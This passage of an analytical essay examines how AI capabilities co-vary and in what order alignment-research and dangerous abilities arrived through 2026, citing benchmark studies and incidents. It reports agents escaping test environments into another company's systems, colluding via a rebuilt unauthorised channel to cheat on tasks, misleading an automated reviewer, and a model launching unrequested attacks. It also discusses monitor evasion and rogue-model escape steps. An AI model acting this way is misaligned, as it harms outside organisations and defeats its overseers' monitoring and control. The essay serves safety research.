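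The appeal to more data is the weak part of this argument, because the worry is about questions on which little data exists. The other advantages would have to make up the difference, and they may be able to. A system that has read the whole literature of every neighbouring field, and can think about a question for the equivalent of years, might reach an expert's judgement without learning the way an expert does. People could also keep the questions that depend most on scarce evidence for themselves. This would slow the work somewhat, and it would be another case of partial deference.

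Greenblatt also mentions that expert-level learning may turn out to require a great deal of computing power. If each new skill cost a million dollars to learn this way, a developer could buy the ten skills still needed for deference for ten million dollars, but a hundred thousand skills would cost a hundred billion. The system could then learn efficiently where it had to without quickly becoming superhuman at everything, though this protection would weaken if the cost fell.

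He isn't confident in any of these reasons. He says the worry makes deference look substantially less attractive relative to other options, and that he has no particular solution if it proves correct. The worry doesn't apply to assistance, and it is a problem for automating most tasks only if the tasks left to people turn out to be too slow or too numerous.

Greenblatt doubts that deference requires efficient learning, and researchers could begin testing this with present models. They could give models and experts the same small body of evidence on an unfamiliar problem with a known but unpublished outcome, and let the models use as much thinking time and as many copies as they liked. If the extra thinking brings the models up to the experts' performance, Greenblatt has good reason for his doubt. If the gap stays the same however long the models think, full deference may have to wait for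 systems that learn as experts do, and people might then have only weeks before those systems became far more capable.

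## How far do different AI capabilities rise together?

Developers can steer AI progress into the safe-and-useful region only if they can raise useful abilities without raising dangerous ones in proportion. If a single underlying quantity sets all of a system's abilities, each level of that quantity corresponds to one capability profile. Progress then follows a fixed path that may or may not pass through the region, and developers control only how fast they move along it. If abilities vary independently, a company can build a system that is excellent at research but hopeless at breaking into computers, and the path depends on what companies choose to work on.

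Researchers study this by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These comparisons measure how closely models follow a common line, but not where that line lies. In the earlier two-axis example, research ability and danger are perfectly correlated both when *D* = 0.6*R* and when *D* = *R*, but the path crosses the region in only one case. A high correlation therefore means that developers have little room to change the path, but it doesn't show whether they need to change it.

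### How principal component analysis works

Researchers usually use principal component analysis, or the closely related factor analysis, to measure how far capabilities rise together. They start from a table of models' test scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each component explains a percentage of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the first component is large and every test counts positively towards it, researchers call it a general factor.

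Take four invented models and two tests, one of research and one of hacking:

| Model | Research | Hacking | Average | Research minus hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 40 | 35 | −10 |
| X | 40 | 30 | 35 | +10 |
| Y | 60 | 70 | 65 | −10 |
| Z | 70 | 60 | 65 | +10 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component is in effect their average, which separates strong models from weak ones and explains 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between the scores, which shows which test a model does relatively better on and explains the other 10%. A model's average alone is enough to predict both of its scores to within 5 points. Someone who knew only the average might reasonably conclude that the two tests measure one general ability plus some noise.

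If the usefulness threshold is 60 on the research test and the manageability limit is 65 on the hacking test, W and X are too weak to be useful, Y is useful but over the limit, and Z is both useful and manageable. Y and Z have the same average, so the component that explains only 10% of the variance determines which of them is both useful and manageable.

### One large component

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trains at different sizes. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component of the scores was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics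 and programming, the third mostly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

Within a model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount of compute. Ability therefore rises predictably when a developer scales up one recipe, but the developer needs a different recipe to change how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

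Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) using only weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Programming ability mattered most for the prediction. This makes it harder to steer AI progress toward useful capabilities and away from dangerous ones, since alignment research and cyberattacks both require programming.

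Later analyses also find a large general component, though its size varies. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found 90% among 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks he used. He gives 40–60% as typical of human intelligence tests.

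The research organisation Epoch AI relies on the same regularity for its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single score. But its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind an earlier version of the index, in which the first component explained only about half the variance.

Some of this disagreement is arithmetic. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

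(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. If every pair of tests had this correlation, the first principal component would explain 87% of the variance in scores with two tests and 75% with seventeen, even though the tests are equally related in both cases.

The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

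The results also depend on which tests and models are chosen. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found a single general factor while the other found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes such conflicts to sets of tests that don't cover the full range of relevant abilities.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer, and lower if they were good at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component was called "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

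Epoch AI compares two explanations of the general factor, the tendency of AI scores on different tasks to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but useless for anything else, whereas early language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

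Benchmark scores look much the same in either world, but developers have far more control over which abilities their systems gain in the contingent world. A company that builds a better alignment researcher in the deep world also gets a better hacker, whereas in the contingent world it could decline to pay for the hacking ability. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though it acknowledges that such training may also improve other abilities.

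*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests a mixture of general and benchmark-specific abilities. It used results for more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. The preferred structure has one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which represents what that benchmark's questions share beyond general ability. The study also estimated how each factor changes with a model's size and how its developer tuned it.

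Model size was mainly associated with the general factor. On the study's scale, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 1.05 in that factor and almost no change in the factor specific to following instructions. Tuning a model to follow instructions was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the instruction-following factor and a fall of 1.03 in the factor specific to "soft" reasoning, though the second estimate was much less stable. If these relationships are causal, developers improve nearly all abilities by making models bigger, and steer the mix of abilities mostly in the later stages of training. The relationships may not be fully causal, because contributors who tune their models differently also differ in other ways.

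Even if AI development didn't have to take its current path, that path can be hard to change. If every large customer wants strong coding agents, every AI company will fund their development, and a company that doesn't will lose business. The general factor would then reflect the market more than the technology, but it would restrict an individual company almost as much as a technical constraint would.

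Models' behaviors seem less correlated with one another than their capabilities are. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a factor analysis on 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, which test things like refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. The researchers interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

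Developers can make several separate choices about a model's behaviour, and some of them can help keep a capable model manageable. For example, teaching a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks is a safeguard, but it does not reduce any ability the model has to carry them out.

### Growing together, arriving apart

Two abilities can improve at the same rate and still reach a given level years apart. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measured such gaps by estimating time horizons in different domains. A time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR inferred the horizons from models' scores on nine existing benchmarks and the time people need for the tasks.

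In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and software, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

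A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was a little under two years behind, which agrees with METR's estimate. If the doubling times stay equal, the delay stays the same however far both abilities rise, and their growth is perfectly correlated on a logarithmic scale. If one ability doubles every four months and the other every 20, the ratio between them grows sixteenfold every 20 months. A two-year delay would keep systems in the safe-and-useful region for a long time, provided the dangerous ability is the one that lags.

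METR considers the individual estimates noisy because many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, so it had to estimate how long people would take. It also studied few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether lagging abilities generally catch up. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, according to its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

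Some abilities may not have started to improve. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities from a theory that psychologists based on more than a century of factor analyses of people's test scores, so the list includes abilities that AI benchmarks tend to skip. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on one of these, storing new long-term memories.

Factor analysis works only on differences between models, so an ability that no system has yet can't contribute to any component, however important it will be once systems have it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, had to remove every test item on which all their models did equally well or badly.

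### Measuring unevenness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure jaggedness directly and describes three kinds of list on which to base a profile. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short and principled but may omit skills that people don't have. A list of practical skills, such as coding or persuasion, is easier to interpret but can run to thousands of entries. A list of deployed impacts covers what people use AI for, so it is relevant to policy but lags behind events. Practical skills seem the most natural choice for locating the safe-and-useful region, because designing an experiment and breaking into a server are both skills.

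For each task, Morris and colleagues take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of *z* across tasks, with each *z* limited to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. A model scores 0 if its lead over people, or its shortfall, is the same on every task.

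Morris and colleagues give a worked example with only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, which gives 0.91. The newer model's index was lower, meaning its performance was more even, because it had improved more in visual puzzles, where the older model was weak. Two tasks can't show whether models are becoming more even in general, and they present the figures only as an illustration.

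The index also doesn't show which capabilities are ahead, so a strong researcher that is bad at hacking gets the same value as a strong hacker that is bad at research. Scores are capped at 3 standard deviations above people, so a system 4 above in research and 10 above in hacking would count as 3 in both. As systems overtake people in every capability, the index could fall to zero while the gap that matters for safety keeps growing. Finding the region where systems are useful for alignment research and still manageable requires the uncapped score for each capability.

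Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or a complex cyber operation takes several abilities together, so a system with very uneven abilities may depend on people to fill its gaps and be less likely to escape control. A rise in a model's weakest abilities can therefore be an early warning. But the same weaknesses may also hold back alignment research. If poor long-term memory prevents both a long research project and a long attack, fixing it brings both closer. Uneven abilities help developers get useful research from a manageable system only where research and attack depend on different abilities.

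### How much room a correlation leaves

Models improve over time at almost everything, and this alone produces correlations. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting each benchmark's straight-line trend over release dates. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so shared improvements over time don't fully explain them. But models released in the same month still differ in size and cost, and most developers train on overlapping collections of text. Either could make abilities rise together without any deep link between them.

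Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. The remainders fell into two groups, difficult reasoning (advanced mathematics and doctoral-level science) and routine execution (school arithmetic and short programs). Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of real trade-offs, because the general factor is close to an equally weighted average of the five scores. Subtracting it forces the remainders to sum to about zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The grouping is more informative than the negative correlations, though it rests on 19 models.

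The general factor also looks largest when a study mixes strong models with weak ones. Among the four invented models above, the average explained 90% of the variance. Between Y and Z alone it explains none, because they have the same average and differ only in which capabilities are stronger. Developers at the frontier are comparing models more like Y and Z. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. The decline fits the same pattern, but four models can have at most three components, so the first would be large even if the scores were unrelated.

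Even a strong correlation between research ability and dangerous ability would leave room for equally useful models to differ in danger. If the correlation is *r*, the spread in danger among models of equal research ability is √(1 − *r*²) times the overall spread, or 44% at a correlation of 0.9. For models released over five years of steady progress, release dates have a standard deviation of about 17 months, so equally useful models would typically differ in danger by the equivalent of seven or eight months of progress. At 0.73, the median correlation in Epoch AI's data, the difference would be about a year. Some of this spread is measurement error, so the real differences are smaller, and a developer would still have to know how to produce the less dangerous model. But even half the spread could determine whether AI progress passes through a narrow stage where systems are useful for alignment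 research and still manageable.

Existing benchmarks don't directly show how closely skill at alignment research rises with the abilities that would make a system hard to control. The tests in these studies mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and computer use. They hardly touch the conceptual side of alignment research, such as recognising a promising question or a flawed argument, and they don't measure whether a system could evade monitoring or hold on to stolen computing power. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes profiling systems on ten cognitive faculties against a sample of people, but it illustrates the method with hypothetical systems, and researchers would still need to link a profile of general faculties to those specific abilities.

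Dangerous abilities such as hacking may improve faster than the abilities that alignment research needs. Training on tasks that a computer can check automatically improves some abilities faster than others, and a program can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded much more easily than whether a research idea was worthwhile.

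## In what order have useful and dangerous abilities arrived so far?

During 2026, companies and independent researchers began to test AI systems directly on alignment research and on the skills a system would need to defeat its safeguards. The results show that systems became able to do some parts of research well before others, and that the dangerous skills are also arriving unevenly. The results don't give exact arrival dates, since a model may have an ability for months before anyone demonstrates it.

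Research involves at least four kinds of work. *Engineering* means writing code and keeping experiments running. *Experiment execution* means carrying out a well-specified experiment and improving on its result. *Research judgement* means choosing the next experiment, deciding what the evidence supports and giving up on dead ends. *Conceptual work* means finding the question and deciding what would count as an answer.

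| Period | Research-relevant abilities | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Claude Opus 4 makes a small model's training code run about 3 times faster (May) | Models complete many separate steps of copying themselves, but not the whole process (April) |
| Second half of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 suggests a better next step than a researcher in 51% of selected cases (November) | Models beat experts on various biology and chemistry tests, but novices using mid-2025 models do not do significantly better in the laboratory |
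| First half of 2026 | Claude agents close 97% of the gap on an alignment problem with a clear score; Claude Mythos Preview makes the training code run about 52 times faster and suggests a better next step in 64% of the selected cases (April) | The length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone doubles every few months (May); Mythos Preview finds over 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities (by June); AI out-persuades champion debaters (June) |
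| July and August 2026 | Agents do all the engineering for two open-ended papers, which expert reviewers reject; Claude agents mitigate ten well-measured alignment failures; Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment and into another company's systems (July); OpenAI finds preliminary signs of Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra (August) |
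| September 2026 | OpenAI says it has an automated research intern | OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyber ability |

The research column lists mostly engineering and running experiments, with a few signs of judgement and no conceptual work. In the danger column, only cyber ability has moved from tests to a serious attack on a real organisation.

### Research that comes with a score

AI systems do best on problems where success can be measured numerically. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open alignment research question of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800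 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-sized models.

Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures used a similar method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work in parallel on each failure. Each agent trains a small open model for about half an hour, gets a score back, shares the result with the other agents and tries again, for up to 48 hours. If the model scores *b* on a benchmark before training and *s* afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed this share of the gap:

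(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third therefore scores zero, though its ordinary average would be 33%. This stops an agent from succeeding by exploiting one benchmark. To see whether other capabilities were damaged, Chen and colleagues tested only general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

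The best methods worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations meant to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it. The agents' best method was also the top scorer of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

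The agents' main advantage may be that they can try things cheaply. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in AI usage, not counting the processors they train on, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the rate Anthropic paid. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea and 30 that didn't. Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones, and 98% of those for sycophancy had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers.

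A smaller trial came closer to the plan of using one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could only write training data for it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

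The fastest measured improvement has also come on tasks with fixed goals. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

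### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question, close to alignment research, was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much for a model for tables to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would, in what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

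The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were clear rejections.

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas. They tested these on small or hand-picked datasets, got weak results and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and human experts later made many of the same criticisms. The agents responded to the tool's reviews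 by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not revisit their study designs.

AI systems may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing the same tool on both good and bad papers would show whether it can tell them apart.

The two experiments used the same model, so a difference in raw ability can't explain why one went so much better. The benchmark took the place of research judgement, because an agent that has one can try 150 methods and keep the one that scores highest. When there is no benchmark, the agent must decide whether a weak result means that the idea is bad or only that the test was, and Kirgis and colleagues found that it usually concluded too soon that the idea was bad.

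Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When one question was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better. R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Claude Opus 5. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models, which would show whether such gains extend to open-ended research.

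Anthropic has a more encouraging measure of judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, a model could win 64% of them and still do worse than the researcher in the many ordinary moments when the researcher chose well.

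Evidence on conceptual work is even thinner. People chose the problem in Anthropic's April experiment, the benchmarks in the August study, and the research questions for the shadow evaluations. None of these studies tested whether an AI system could come up with a worthwhile alignment problem of its own. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Such problems have no benchmark, and much of the difficulty is working out what a good one would measure.

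### What companies report about their own research

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that follows human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August, the company's research staff were using about three agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet in the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. By this description, the intern does the engineering and runs the experiments while people supply the judgement.

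Anthropic has built an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction, but no area is fully autonomous. The index measures how people and AI share the work, so it can't show whether the AI makes good decisions about what to research.

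Both companies measured themselves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about model use, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

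METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless thinks the gain is already large. Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this he estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output there. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, so the true figure is lower if code has become longer or less valuable. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

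### Cyber ability

Cyber ability has advanced furthest of the dangerous abilities. Cyber operations are easy to check automatically, and CSIS points out that they take place entirely on computers, so a model can carry them out without physical labor or materials. Claude did well at alignment research that met the same two conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months. Mythos Preview was also used outside tests, in a defensive programme. Anthropic reported that in the programme's first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that repairing them became the slow part of defence. This work was useful, but an attacker with the same ability could look for vulnerabilities to exploit.

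In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was stronger evidence because the agents faced real defences rather than ones built for a test. They had to sustain a long operation across several systems with little or no human help. CSIS adds that weeks earlier, agents still in training had been coordinating to cheat on impossible tasks. Later, other companies' models also escaped from cyber tests.

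On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and paused some training in the same period. The rating describes what the model could do without restrictions, so it doesn't by itself show that Astra is above the manageability limit.

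### Biology, persuasion and self-replication

AI models' biological ability looks quite different in written tests and in the laboratory. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 10% succeeded without AI, about 34% would succeed with it.

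Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work itself in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Among 153 participants, those using mid-2025 models were not significantly more likely to complete a multistage procedure. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect at that time, but it could have missed a moderate one. If 5% of people could finish without help and AI doubled that rate, two groups of about 76 would produce roughly four and eight successes, a difference chance could easily explain. The models are also more than a year old.

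Anthropic's assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5, sounds more serious. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, because a state laboratory already has equipment, materials and trained staff and may mainly need expert advice, while a novice with the same advice still has to get the materials and learn to handle them. In August, expert researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. The researchers had to provide DNA synthesis and extensive screening themselves.

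Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But political influence also requires an audience and a way to reach it, as CSIS points out, and a model doesn't automatically have either.

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, requires a chain of abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025) divides these into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. The models of early 2025 could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. Several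 stronger generations have appeared since, with gains in cyber ability that are directly relevant to some of these steps, so that conclusion is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Ability and inclination

A model can have a dangerous ability and never use it against its developer's wishes. Evidence of what models *can* do therefore has to stay separate from evidence of what they *tend* to do, though many tests combine them. The chance that a model completes an attack that nobody asked for is

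P(completes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

In September, The Next Web reported on a test of GPT-6 Astra by the UK AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have attempted attacks far more often, or it may have succeeded more often when it did. For example, if both models attempted attacks in 30% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, so only ability grew. Either change increases the practical danger, but better training can reduce how often a model attempts attacks, while greater ability calls for stronger defences or a less capable model.

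In January 2026, Thomas Kwa thought AI systems' research-relevant skills, such as software engineering and mathematics, were improving faster than their misbehaviour was worsening or their ability to sabotage covertly was growing. He knew of no scaling law by which misalignment predictably gets worse as capabilities improve. He therefore thought serious danger by the time of a twofold speedup would require sudden jumps in both misalignment and sabotage ability. He was less sure about research taste, because its benchmarks are poor, and he worried that models might begin to reason in a form that people can't read.

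His claim about research skills has held up for engineering and running experiments. The evidence on misbehaviour is mixed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts by their agents, mostly rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases the agent tried to mislead an automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Raj reports that in August Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its internal agents' decisions. These rates are low, but Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions, so the monitor blocked over 20,000 of them.

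Kwa also said he would change his mind if research taste stagnated and misalignment became more frequent or more egregious. The July breach was egregious. Research taste hasn't clearly stagnated, because Anthropic's measure of it rose over the winter, but it was weak in the shadow evaluations. Kwa can therefore keep his view by his own test, though half of that test depends on research taste, the ability researchers measure worst. These events leave covert sabotage largely untested. OpenAI's agents weren't being very covert, since OpenAI discovered their early coordination after it caused an outage, and Chen and colleagues say their own agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

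If his later estimate is right that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, one kind of twofold speedup has already happened without a catastrophe. But AI progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers still have to share, so doubling their output need not double the pace of progress, and the stage he was discussing may still lie ahead.

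In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak is pessimistic more about the consequences of misbehaviour than about its frequency. If training halves the rate at which agents misbehave, but greater ability makes each case four times as damaging, expected harm doubles even though the model is better aligned by the usual measures. Kwa and Barak can both be right, because Kwa was comparing research skills with the rate of misbehaviour, while Barak was comparing alignment with the stakes. The July breach fits Barak's concern. Agents have cheated on tests for years, but this time they were able to break into another company while doing it.

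Barak also saw no very significant scheming or collusion among models in March, so developers could use some models to monitor others. By July, however, OpenAI's agents were sharing an unauthorised channel, which they had rebuilt within days of OpenAI patching the weaknesses they had used. They were colluding to beat a test, though that isn't the same as scheming. Monitoring by models still caught a good deal elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the monitor that found the cheating ran on the same model as the agents. Nobody knows how much it missed, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what the model is doing, safeguards weaken and the manageability limit falls, even if the model has gained no new dangerous skill.

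Barak rejected the idea that models were already aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expected progress to take many rounds of experiments, and thought AI could help with these but would not be a "magic bullet". The August results fit his view quite closely. Claude's agents ran hundreds of short experiments on known failures and made real progress, but people first had to identify the failures and build the tests.

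### Did cyber ability arrive before conceptual research?

On the evidence to September 2026, dangerous cyber ability arrived before the ability to do open-ended research. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber ability within weeks of the release of shadow evaluations in which other leading models had failed to answer open-ended research questions. Part of this gap may come from measurement. A successful attack is obvious, whereas experts can take months to show that an AI has had an important idea, so a model might have conceptual ability for some time before anyone confirms it. The shadow evaluations also didn't include Astra. Giving one model both a cyber test and an open-ended alignment question in the same month would make the comparison much fairer.

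The ability to run experiments arrived at about the same time as cyber ability, and partly in the same model. Mythos Preview made the training code 52 times faster in April, and within weeks it was finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Both rely on writing and testing code over long periods, so it isn't surprising that they came together. For someone who only wants help with well-measured alignment failures, useful systems arrived no later than the most serious cyber incidents. Claude's agents produced their first result of this kind three months before the breach at Hugging Face.

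A plan that relies on AI for research judgement or new concepts is in a worse position, because those abilities haven't arrived yet and systems with Critical cyber ability already exist. Cyber ability alone doesn't make a system unmanageable. A rogue model would also have to obtain computing power, keep its copies running and avoid discovery for long enough to do catastrophic harm, and good safeguards can interfere at each of these stages. But the safeguards must hold against capable attackers until the missing research abilities arrive, and the results so far don't show how long that will take.

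## Will AI speed up capabilities research before alignment research?

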